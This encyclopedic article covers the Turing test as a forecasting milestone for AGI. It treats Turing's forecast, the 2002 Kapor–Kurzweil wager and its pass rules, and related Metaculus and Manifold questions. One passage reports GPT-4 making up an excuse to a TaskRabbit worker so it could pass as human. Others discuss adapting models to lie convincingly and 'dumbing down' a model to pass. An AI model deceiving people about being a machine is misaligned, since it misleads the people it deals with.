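# The Turing test as a milestone for artificial general intelligence in forecasts and public bets

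## How a thought experiment became a date to bet on

The Turing test is a test in which judges converse by text with hidden humans and a machine and try to tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, and for the next half century it interested mainly philosophers and the organisers of chatbot contests. Since 2002 people have also staked money or reputation on the year in which a machine will pass. Many of them treat that year as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed exact definition but roughly means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this term is defined by effects instead of abilities, a fairly narrow system that remade the economy could be transformative without being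 AGI. The Turing test does not directly measure either.

### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge (Turing's word was "interrogator"), who questions both to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing wanted the answers typewritten, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the judge could not identify the players by voice. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before.

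Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place. Bets use this basic setup, in which one judge communicates by text with one machine and one human. The human, called the confederate, tries to convince the judge that they are human. The judge may ask about anything, and the machine may lie or make mistakes on purpose. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621, which is too low by 100.

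The forecast comes at the start of the paper's sixth section. Turing believed that in about fifty years' time people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits, a little over 100 megabytes, to play the game so well that an average judge, given five minutes to put questions, would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling correctly which was which. If judges could not tell machine from human at all, they would be right half the time, by luck. So Turing's line lies between luck and certainty, and a judge at 70 per cent is still right much more often than wrong. (Some researchers now report that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have crossed it.)

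Turing's sentence was about one average judge's chance of a correct answer. Popular accounts, such as History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, often turn it into a claim about fooling 30 per cent of judges. The two readings agree if every judge holds a single session but can differ if judges hold several. Turing also did not call the 70 per cent line a pass. His opening question compares the judge's errors about the machine with the judge's errors in the man-and-woman game, and the philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper, treats that comparison as part of scoring the test. The paper therefore contains two candidates for a pass rule (the statement of how many judges the machine must fool, and how far).

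Two years later Turing sounded more cautious. In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between him, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, published as Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*. The game now had a jury instead of a single judge, and the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Each jury would give many verdicts, some of them about a real man. Newman raised the possibility of a contest with "no questions barred", and Turing estimated that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in it, which means 2052 at the earliest.

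Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the broadcast scripts, quotes these words in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* and concludes that Turing's supposed prediction of a pass around the year 2000 is a myth. She is probably half right. The 1950 sentence concerns an average judge with five minutes, and the 1952 remark concerns a contest with no limit on the questions, so Turing could have believed both without contradiction. But he also wrote in 1950 that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described", so he did tie the year 2000 to some kind of trial. He left two dates some fifty years apart, the earlier for an easy version of the test and the later for a hard one.

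It is not clear that Turing meant anyone to run the test, and Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that he did not. Turing's paper contains four different line-ups (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and never fixes the number of judges. Turing specified only that the judges should be "average" and, in the 1952 broadcast, that they should not be experts on machines. Gonçalves reads the figure of 30 per cent mistaken identifications as rhetoric, a round number for a future culture in which people talk of thinking machines without objection. He also points out that Turing considered it a form of cheating to prepare a machine specially for the game, and infers that no one has ever staged a real Turing test. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, called the paper propaganda and remembered Turing reading parts of it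 aloud with a giggle.

However, Turing did imagine the practical arrangements, including several judges and statistics on how often they were right, but only to explain why he was not proposing to try the test straight away. Gonçalves seems to have the better case about what Turing intended. Intention matters less for betting, since bettors can write whatever terms they like, but Turing's paper does not give them a finished set to copy.

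Many readers still treated the forecast as a target. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, set the goal of building a system that wins the game at least 30 per cent of the time. It predicted success within another fifty years, based on estimates that the human brain stores at most about 10^14 bytes and performs about 10^14 operations a second, and that computers were catching up with simple brains on both measures. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) described Turing as strikingly accurate about memory, because home computers with 128 megabytes became common around the turn of the millennium, but wrong about conversation. The record holder in 2009 was Elbot, a program that had convinced 3 of 12 judges, and the general opinion was still that a pass was only a matter of years away.

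### Why a bet needs written terms

Two honest people who bet on "AGI by 2029" could look at the same machines at the end of that year and disagree about who has won. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) gives two answers about the same machines, depending on the definition of AI. He holds that AI has not yet succeeded as the scientific project of finding out how far computation can reproduce cognition, but that it has succeeded in the sense most of the public now uses, a computer that people can talk to and that answers their questions.

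A resolution criterion is the written condition for deciding whether the prediction in a bet or forecasting question has come true. For a Turing test, it has to specify who the judges are, how long they may talk, what the confederates may do, whether the machine's makers may coach it for the test, and what happens if nobody organises a test before the deadline. It also includes a pass rule, which sets the threshold for passing. The term "Turing test" doesn't specify any of these details. Rapaport remarks that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only a variety of similar tests, some closer to the rules of the imitation game than others.

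A single judge or human confederate can decide the result of a Turing test. Elbot fooled 3 of 12 judges, or 25 per cent. Fooling one more would have brought it to 33 per cent, past the 30 per cent rule in *What Next?*, but hardly anyone would have wanted to pay out on AGI in 2009 because of one judge. According to a Wikipedia article from June 2014, reprinted by History of Information, programs in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing-test contest, fooled a judge only once between 2009 and 2012, and only because the human confederate was pretending to be a chatbot.

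Websites that collect forecasts from strangers depend on resolution criteria even more than private bettors do. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users forecast a probability or a date, and the site displays the community median (the middle forecast) and scores users after the question resolves. On a play-money prediction market such as Manifold, users buy shares in an answer with tokens, and the share price serves as the crowd's estimate of that answer's probability.

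One advantage of the Turing test as a criterion is that people can use it without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. Turing thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and on the radio in 1952 he declined to define thinking. Gonçalves quotes John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two founders of AI research, who in the 1950s counted it an advantage that the test involved no "metaphysical notions of consciousness, ego and the like". Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, writes in the Alan Turing Home Page's *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that the test lets Turing avoid saying what consciousness is and seems to supply an objective criterion. Another advantage is that a test by text can be public, because it leaves a transcript that any layperson can read and dispute. Once there is a pass rule, the judges' votes also give a yes or a no.

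The Turing test also looked general, unlike a contest in a single skill. Turing thought the question-and-answer method could take in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample questions include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. His 1948 version of the game used chess instead of conversation. Gonçalves traces the change to a seminar in Manchester in October 1949, where the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as evidence of intelligence because its rules can be written down. Nobody can write down the rules of good conversation. If the judges may raise any subject, a machine that passes presumably has some understanding of many subjects, which is roughly why passing came to stand in for AGI.

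Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion for thinking, but he knew it was not an exact substitute. He conceded that a machine might lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does. Copeland concludes that success may be sufficient for thinking but cannot be necessary. If no machine passes by a bet's deadline, that therefore does not show that AGI has failed to arrive.

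McCarthy and Shannon worried that a machine might pass the test by looking up its replies in an enormous "dictionary" that held a response to every possible conversation, which few would call thinking. Copeland replies that no actual computer could store such a table and search it in a reasonable time. Newman had made a similar point in the 1952 discussion about a chess program that works through every possible game, and Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. Copeland's reply answers the dictionary objection, but it does not show that every machine able to pass in practice must be intelligent, since there may be ways of passing that need less storage and time than a complete table.

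### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who had founded companies in speech recognition, pattern recognition and music synthesis, probably did the most to attach a calendar year to the test. In a 1991 *Computerworld* interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits, he complained that people stop counting a capability as AI once engineers have mastered it. He noted that machine vision was already a $300 million business, yet nobody thought of it as AI. This gave him a reason to like a fixed target, because written terms at least make such changes in the standard visible.

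In the same interview, Kurzweil made an argument that makes equality with humans seem momentous, though it gives no date for a Turing test. He reasoned that once computers equal human intelligence in some areas, they will necessarily be far superior in others, because they already remember billions of facts and retrieve them very fast. A machine that can read one book, for example, can go on to read every book. Anyone who accepts this will see a pass as the moment just before machines overtake people, and will care a great deal about its date. The argument is weakest at its first step, equality with humans, because a machine might match people in five minutes of typed conversation and still lack much else that what Kurzweil called "essential human functionality" would have to include.

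Ray Kurzweil's forecasts appeared in three books, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based his dates on extrapolating the exponential growth of technology over several decades, a method related to the counting argument in *What Next?*. According to History of Information, he predicted in 1990 that machines would be able to pass the Turing test around 2020, and by 2005 he had changed the year to 2029. Secondary accounts disagree about these dates, and a reprint of Wikipedia is weak evidence, so 2020 is best treated as approximate.

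The 2029 date is better supported. Kurzweil must have settled on it before the 2005 book, because his 2002 wager of $20,000 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor already uses it. He probably made the change in the 1999 book, which has a chapter on the year 2029. If so, and if the figure for 1990 is also right, he predicted both times that a machine would pass the test in thirty years. He did not change the date after that. Hodges records that Kurzweil drew wide press coverage in 2008 when he told a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, within a year of his date for the Turing test.

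## The Kapor–Kurzweil wager of 2002

In 2002, Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor made a public bet on Kurzweil's date. The prediction in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor made the prediction and Kurzweil challenged it. If no machine passes, Kapor wins and $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If a machine does pass, the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

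The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the bet through its website Long Bets and planned it as the site's first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern explains how the site works in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. A predictor pays a $50 fee, and both sides put up equal stakes of at least $200. The foundation invests the money until the bet ends and keeps half of the growth. Winnings can only go to charity, which keeps the site legal in the United States. Because stakes must be equal, Kapor and Kurzweil presumably put up $10,000 each.

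Because the stakes are equal, they show very little about how confident either man was. Kapor presumably thought a pass less likely than not and Kurzweil thought the reverse, but either could have been 51 or 99 per cent sure. The bet is also a poor way to raise money, and the men's real stake was their reputations. Gwern assumes that the foundation's fund grows by 3 per cent a year at best and the stock market by 7 per cent, and calculates that beyond about 18 years even a bettor who is certain to win would do better to buy shares. On those assumptions, over this bet's 27 years, $10,000 would bring the winner's charity about $44,000 through Long Bets and about $62,000 through shares.

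### How a session works

Kurzweil (2002) prepared the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them on 9 April 2002 in *A Wager on the Turing Test*. They set the length of the questioning but leave the sophistication of the judges and confederates almost entirely open.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third who can represent a "middle ground" position. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. If either man is unavailable, the foundation replaces him with the person who best represents the views in his 2002 essay. Kapor used to sit on the foundation's board, which might become awkward if the foundation ever had to choose the third member.

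The committee appoints three judges and three confederates, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. The confederates and one computer are the four candidates. In each trial, every judge interviews every candidate for two hours by instant messaging, for a total of 8 hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The interviews in Turing's forecast last five minutes. All the candidates should respond in as human a way as possible, but none of them has to tell the truth, and even the confederates may invent a life story.

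After the interviews, each judge gives a verdict of "human" or "machine" on each candidate and also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The pass rule has two parts:

- **Verdict test:** at least two of the three judges must take the computer for a human.
- **Rank test:** the computer's median rank, the middle one of the three ranks it receives, must be at least equal to the median rank of two of the three confederates.

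The computer has to pass both tests, but it could pass one and fail the other. Suppose, for example, that each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, and that the ranks are as follows.

| | Computer | Confederate 1 | Confederate 2 | Confederate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

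Judges A and B both take confederate 3 for the machine, so the computer passes the verdict test. But its median rank of 2 equals or exceeds that of only one confederate, so it fails the rank test and the trial. One judge's ranking of two candidates can decide a trial. If judge B had ranked the computer third and confederate 2 second, the computer's median would have risen to 3, confederate 2's would have fallen to 2, and the computer would have passed both tests.

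A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules contain no method for combining the results. The computer might need to pass one trial, most of them or all of them. With an even chance in each of three independent trials, a machine would pass at least one trial seven times in eight, but all three only one time in eight. The committee can presumably choose a method in the detailed procedures it has to write. It would do better to choose before anyone has seen the machine perform, since afterwards each side will know which method suits it.

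The committee also has to write the judges' instructions, and the rules leave open whether the judges will know that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine. A judge who knows this has to pick the least convincing candidate, whereas a judge who doesn't could call all four human.

### Who counts as human, and who can call a session

All committee members, judges and confederates must be humans "as that term is understood in the year 2001". The definition excludes people who have enhanced their intelligence with machines, whether internal (such as neural implants) or external (a separate computer), and people genetically enhanced beyond the human level of 2001. The clause about external computers probably looked like a formality when Kurzweil wrote it, but today it would bar a judge from asking a chatbot to suggest questions or analyse the answers. A strictly literal reading might disqualify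 almost everybody, because even a phone could count as an enhancement. Kurzweil called phones "an extension of our mind" in a 2024 conversation hosted by the venture-capital firm Bessemer and transcribed in its *AI escape velocity*. The sensible reading is surely that nobody may use machine help during the test.

The rules define a computer much more loosely, as any non-biological intelligence, including both hardware and software, that contains no living neurons. They do not prohibit developers from training a system specifically for the test.

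The foundation, Kurzweil or any other committee member may call a session at any time, and the caller selects the computer. A committee member who calls an early session must pay for it or raise the money. The foundation can refuse to conduct more than two early sessions if it finds them too great an administrative burden. The rules also refer to a final session in 2029, which the caller does not have to fund, but do not specify who will call it, choose the computer or pay for it.

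Only Kurzweil can benefit from early sessions. He wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and if a session fails, he loses only the money and suffers some embarrassment. Kapor cannot win early unless Kurzweil gives up. The end-of-2029 deadline also clarifies the headline prediction, since "by 2029" could otherwise mean before that year begins.

The two men can change the rules by agreement, but only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, infeasible to carry out, or in conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine. The last ground is the most likely to cause trouble. If a machine passed and Kapor thought it plainly lacked human-level intelligence, he could argue that the rules had failed to do what Turing wanted, but he could not change them without Kurzweil's consent. If either man were unavailable, however, the committee could change the rules,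 and its third member might well be decisive.

### Why Kapor expected machines to fail

Kapor's essay on the bet's page begins with the breadth of the test. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, or winning the quiz show Jeopardy, because he thought both relied on storing and recalling facts. A judge in a Turing test can go from art to science to personal history and ask the candidate to connect them through an unusual analogy. Kapor thought a machine was much less likely to match people at this, and he suspected that those who expected it to had too low an opinion of people.

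Kapor's central argument is that a computer cannot have human experiences because it has no sense organs or feelings. People, by contrast, are conscious, have bodies in constant exchange with their surroundings, and have emotions that shape what they can think. He concludes that a smart judge "bent on exposing it" can catch a computer by asking about such experiences. This depends on having judges like that, but the rules don't guarantee any and leave the selection to the committee's "best judgment".

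Kapor then asked how a machine could acquire the knowledge it would need. Kurzweil answered that it would read scanned books. Kapor objected that the problem was "what the computer does not know and cannot know". He argued that people learn mainly from experience, with book learning added on top, and that most of what they know about physical, perceptual and emotional life is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and people cannot fully put it into words. If so, a machine that had read everything would have a savant's store of facts but would still be easy to tell from an ordinary person.

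Kapor also pointed to the field's record. Programs of the 1950s played checkers and proved theorems in geometry, and their early success led researchers to expect far more than followed. In the 1980s investors put money into expert systems, programs that work from a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, and many of the companies failed. Kapor doubted that Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain would do better, because nobody knew whether information processing was all that mattered in a brain, or how closely thinking depended on hormones. He expected the comparison of the brain to a computer to fall out of use, as the older comparison to a telephone switchboard had.

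### Why Kurzweil expected a pass

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he multiplied one hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 operations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 operations a second for a human brain. That target is 200 times the estimate in *What Next?*. He expected conventional silicon chips to reach it before 2020. He counted Moore's law, the steady shrinking of the transistors on a chip, as the fifth technology in a row to give exponential growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. He thought three-dimensional chips would take over when it ran out in about fifteen years.

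Kurzweil conceded that the software would be harder than the hardware. He proposed finding out how the brain works and copying its principles. Scientists had already reverse-engineered about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, he wrote. He expected that within 20 to 25 years, an estimate he called conservative, people would be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to record its connections from close up.

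Kurzweil did not think that the brain's complexity ruled this out. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, far too little to specify the brain's 100 trillion connections. He concluded that the genome must describe a fairly simple process that starts with much random wiring and lets experience organise it. A machine built the same way would need an education, but it could get one quickly by reading all of human literature and the contents of millions of websites once it had mastered basic language. The date mattered so much to Kurzweil because he believed that only fully human intelligence could pass a properly designed test.

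Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, answered Kapor’s objections on the day he published the rules. He wrote that machines would also have bodies, real or virtual. He agreed that responding properly to emotion is the most complex thing people do and said this ability would be a main target of the reverse engineering. On consciousness, he answered that the test measures performance, so a machine needs only to model itself and others and talk accordingly. He accepted the criticism of expert systems and said future AI would rely on recognising patterns.

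Kurzweil called the point about tacit knowledge Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would learn from dealing directly with people as well as from books, and could observe huge amounts of human interaction in virtual reality over the web. He also admitted that a machine has an extra handicap, because a false life story is harder to defend than a true one. A machine would therefore have to surpass ordinary human intelligence to pass for a person, and he was betting that one would.

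### How the arguments fared

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable connection strengths. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, then tune its behaviour with examples and ratings from people. A participant in a World Science Festival discussion called the result "an approximation of how people use words" and said it was always going to improve with more data. Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil described this method in 2002, but most of their arguments are relevant to it.

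Kurzweil was broadly right about hardware. РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a Russian news agency's profile of him, gives the speed of modern systems in exaflops. One exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, 50 times his estimate for the brain. The large networks behind today's chatbots would have been unaffordable without that growth in computing power.

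Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from. Developers built machines that converse fluently without scanning a brain through its capillaries or copying it region by region. The scanning technology is also behind his schedule. He expected it to be feasible between 2022 and 2027, but in the RIA Novosti profile he predicts that tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries in the early 2030s. Kapor's doubts about reverse engineering the brain were sound, but they mattered less than he thought because developers found another way.

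Kurzweil's more abstract description of learning has held up better. Developers do start a network with random connection strengths and let training organise them, and the training program is short compared with the trained network. He was also right that hand-written rules would give way to pattern recognition, and that machines would read more or less everything. But he expected a machine to master basic language before it read, whereas language models acquired their language by reading. In the Bessemer conversation he said that in 1999 he had predicted "things like large language models". His 2002 essay supports that only in part, because it describes a machine that copies the brain's design and then studies books.

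Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge, that people leave the important things unwritten, was reasonable, but it has held up the worst. People have written billions of pages in which they complain, flirt, console one another and describe their aches, and a system that predicts such text well has to pick up much of the unstated knowledge behind it. Fortune (2026), in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, reports that Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, tested models with classic questions on theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person thinks or knows. GPT-3, released in 2020, answered 40 per cent correctly and GPT-4 answered 95 per cent, although nobody had deliberately built the ability in. The excerpt also describes GPT-4 trying to recruit workers on the errand site TaskRabbit. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse for being unable to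 solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it was in effect trying to pass as human.

This evidence doesn't settle the bet in Kurzweil's favour. Classic test questions appear in textbooks and articles, so a model may have been trained on them or on similar ones, and answering them is much easier than convincing a suspicious judge for two hours. Kapor could still be right that such a judge will find something that only a person with a body would know. But his claim that a machine educated on text would be as easy to spot as a savant now looks wrong.

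Both men also seem to have overestimated the importance of bodies. Kapor thought a machine would fail because it lacked a body, and Kurzweil promised to supply a virtual one. Language models learned to talk plausibly about taste and pain without a physical or virtual body. Kurzweil's idea of learning from direct contact with people probably most resembles the tuning stage, in which people rate a model's answers, but this involves much less contact than growing up among people.

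### What the two men have said since, and whether anyone has called a session

Kurzweil has kept his prediction of 2029. In the Bessemer conversation of early 2024, he traced it to 1999, which fits the 1999 book, and said the date was turning out to be "pessimistic". He also said that people would claim a machine had passed before one really had, and that a pass "wouldn't be real until most agree". He expected such agreement to start forming in 2025. The wager does not require general agreement. Kurzweil would win if a machine passed a session in front of three judges, even if most people disagreed, but he could not win on general agreement without a session.

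Later in 2024, Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that his 1999 prediction had covered both the Turing test and AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". He returns to the bet in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to Christopher Wink's reading notes, Kurzweil now expects that by 2029 AI will pass an even more rigorous test that he helped establish.

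In 2002 Kurzweil said that a machine would need more than human intelligence to defend a false life story. In an undated machine transcript on Coconote, apparently of a talk by Kurzweil, the speaker argues that language models already answer such a range of questions, and so quickly, that developers have to "dumb it down" to get a convincing Turing test.

Kurzweil probably still holds the same view, but news reports from 2026 are weak evidence for it. The March profile in РИА Новости repeats the 2029 date but does not say when he made the remarks it quotes. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, published in May, took its account from the Bessemer conversation of two years earlier.

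Kapor seems to have made no public comment on the bet in these years, so it is unclear whether recent models have changed his mind. His last known remark dates from 2014, when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether a chatbot that had supposedly passed the Turing test was good enough to settle the wager. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records his reply as "Not at all". Kurzweil did not claim victory either.

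There is no public sign that anyone has called a Turing test session for the wager. Barnett (2020) opened a Metaculus question on the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, which was still unresolved on 30 October 2025. In a May 2026 copy of the prediction market *AGI When?*, one user doubts that anyone has planned a test, while another reads the terms as committing Long Bets to holding one in 2029.

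The second user also argues that Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet, because developers train their models to be honest and no one will ever train one to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. This probably goes too far, since whoever calls a session selects the computer, and Kurzweil could look for a small team willing to adapt a model to lie that well.

Kurzweil has probably not held a session yet because he gains almost nothing by hurrying. The models keep improving, the winnings go to the same charity whenever he wins, and he has until the end of 2029. The time required is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the interviews for a three-trial session would take only 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the confederates'. The lack of a session so far is therefore very weak evidence of how a current model would do in one.

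The bet could also end without a test if one side conceded. Gwern recounts that Ted Seides, who had bet on Long Bets that hedge funds would beat an index fund chosen by Warren Buffett, conceded in May 2017, before the term was up. Users of *AGI When?* have raised the same possibility for the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. Kapor might concede if he came to believe that machines could pass, or Kurzweil might if no suitable machine were available.

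## Turing-test questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms let anyone with an account make the same kind of prediction as the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, which needs a committee, three judges and someone to call a session. Each platform question has its own resolution criterion. Some questions resolve positively as soon as a machine passes a Turing test. Others are composite questions, which require a single system to meet several conditions at once, including passing a Turing test. People quote dates from both kinds as dates for AGI, so it matters which criterion a question uses.

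### Questions that need only a pass

Two questions use the terms of the wager. Barnett's Metaculus question of May 2020 is about whether an AI will complete the wager's test before 2030, while Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* is about who wins the money. The Manifold market resolves YES only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, and a clarification on its page rules out any other Turing test. The two questions could resolve differently if Kapor conceded without a test. The foundation would presumably announce a win for Kurzweil, and the Manifold market would resolve YES. But on a literal reading of its title, Barnett's question should resolve NO, because no AI would have completed the test.

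In July 2022, Barnett opened the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which does not depend on the wager. He has recommended it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than an earlier Metaculus question, so he is willing to define AGI by a conversation test alone.

Under Barnett's terms, a Turing test is any trial in which an AI system is instructed to pretend to be a human participant and judges are instructed to tell it apart from the human confederates. Organisers can choose the format and media, as long as participants may use natural language. Only a test that is "long", "informed" and "adversarial" counts. In a long test, the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours. In an informed test, every judge and confederate has an expert's understanding of contemporary AI and how it fails. In an adversarial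 test, the judges make an honest effort to expose the machine, and the confederates make an honest effort to show that they are human. Expert confederates, like expert judges, make the test harder for the machine, because a confederate who knows what models do badly can deliberately do it well.

The pass rule requires at least 50 per cent of the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20 per cent of the confederates. Barnett gives the example of a test with five confederates, where 20 per cent is one person. If each judge names one participant as the suspected AI, the AI passes when at least half the judges name a human. With ten confederates, the AI would have to outrank two of them, and with only one, it would have to outrank that one. The difficulty of the test therefore varies considerably with the number of confederates the organisers invite.

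Barnett's test requires more expertise from the people than the wager does and sets a lower pass mark for the machine. Kurzweil's rules let the committee decide how expert the judges should be, but the computer must fool two of the three judges and also match two of the three human confederates in the ranking. Barnett requires experts throughout, and the AI passes if half the judges rank it above a fifth of the humans.

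The definition of "long" is ambiguous. Two consecutive hours "with judges" could mean two hours with each judge, as in the wager, or two hours in total, so that six judges with twenty minutes each would be enough. Barnett probably meant two hours with each judge, since twenty minutes is not a long conversation, but an organiser with a limited budget would have a reason to prefer the other reading.

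The question resolves on the date someone first publishes a credible document showing that an AI has passed such a test. Metaculus administrators decide whether the test was well designed and met the terms. They will also try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. Barnett wants all the human participants to understand that they fail together if the AI passes. Any university or company could run the test without permission, but none has to, and the question stays open until 2100.

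Manifold's market *AGI When?* has much looser terms. It resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". The test need not be run, so the market could in principle resolve on someone's opinion of whether a model would pass. For detailed criteria, the description refers traders to either Barnett's question or the Long Bets wager, although these have different pass rules. It also states that the criteria are "still in draft form". One trader took "high quality" to mean that the judges would be AI experts, the confederates would have science doctorates and each interview would last hours. Another wondered what percentage "reliably" would mean.

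Despite this vagueness, Manifold uses the market to set the "Big Clock" on its AI page, so visitors who read the clock as a countdown to AGI are seeing a forecast about a conversation test. To justify using the test as a stand-in for AGI, the market's description quotes a Metaculus passage. It says that a test of this quality should be extremely difficult for an AI that lacks extensive knowledge of the world, mastery of language, common sense, great skill at deception and the ability to reason at least as well as people do. Deception is on the list because the test requires it, but an AI could do every job in an office without being good at it.

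According to its description, the market is meant to find the community's median prediction, but one user explains that the year at the top of the page is an average of all the years, weighted by their probability. If traders move 10 percentage points of probability from 2030 to 2045, the average becomes a year and a half later, but the median may not change. Traders also treat the last year on offer as covering every later year, so a pass in 2080 would count in the average as if it had come around mid-century.

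### Two lists of conditions

Composite questions are meant to get closer to AGI by adding other kinds of tasks. The best-known list of tasks comes from Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The question's label changed from AGI to "weakly general AI", but its four conditions stayed the same. They appear word for word in both an early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the later text reposted in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The early copy describes this standard as arguably somewhat lower than the one in a separate Metaculus question about human–machine parity in an adversarial test.

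To count as weakly general, one system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize"
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the data set Winogrande, on which people also score above 90 per cent
- reach the 75th percentile of students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
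- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "The sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide", the word "it" means the sofa, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", it means the door. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2012 as an improvement on the Turing test, so Anthony's list contains both the original test and its intended replacement. The list also includes the game Montezuma's Revenge, because it gives points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets very little feedback.

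Anthony described all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. This is optimistic about the SAT, since about three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile.

The harder list belongs to a Metaculus question on the first general AI system, without the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors it, copied its terms. Here the tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans". The system has to:

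- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files, as people do in ordinary messaging apps
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, once someone has given it suitable robotic hardware
- answer at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly in every subject, and 90 per cent on average, in a large knowledge exam by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, now usually called MMLU
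- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with its first answer to each

The condition about first answers matters because researchers sometimes let a model write many programs for one problem and count the best. APPS scores can be much higher under that method.

This list's Turing test is similar in length to Barnett's, and its judges are likewise told to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants. But it does not require experts and sets no percentage for a pass. The system must pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed. Pictures and sound prevent a text-only model from cheating, but they also help the human confederates, who can easily record a voice message in a noisy kitchen, for example.

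Both lists require a single unified system, which should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the objects it sees while it plays the game or builds the car. This is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs that share only a menu. It is probably the most important requirement in either question, because one system that does all four tasks without special preparation for them is likely to be able to do many others. We would learn little from four separate programs that can each do one task. But the definition doesn't specify how much specialised machinery a unified system may contain. A language model that can talk about everything but leaves the robot arm to a separate control program might satisfy the examples, even though it is much like a collection of specialised programs.

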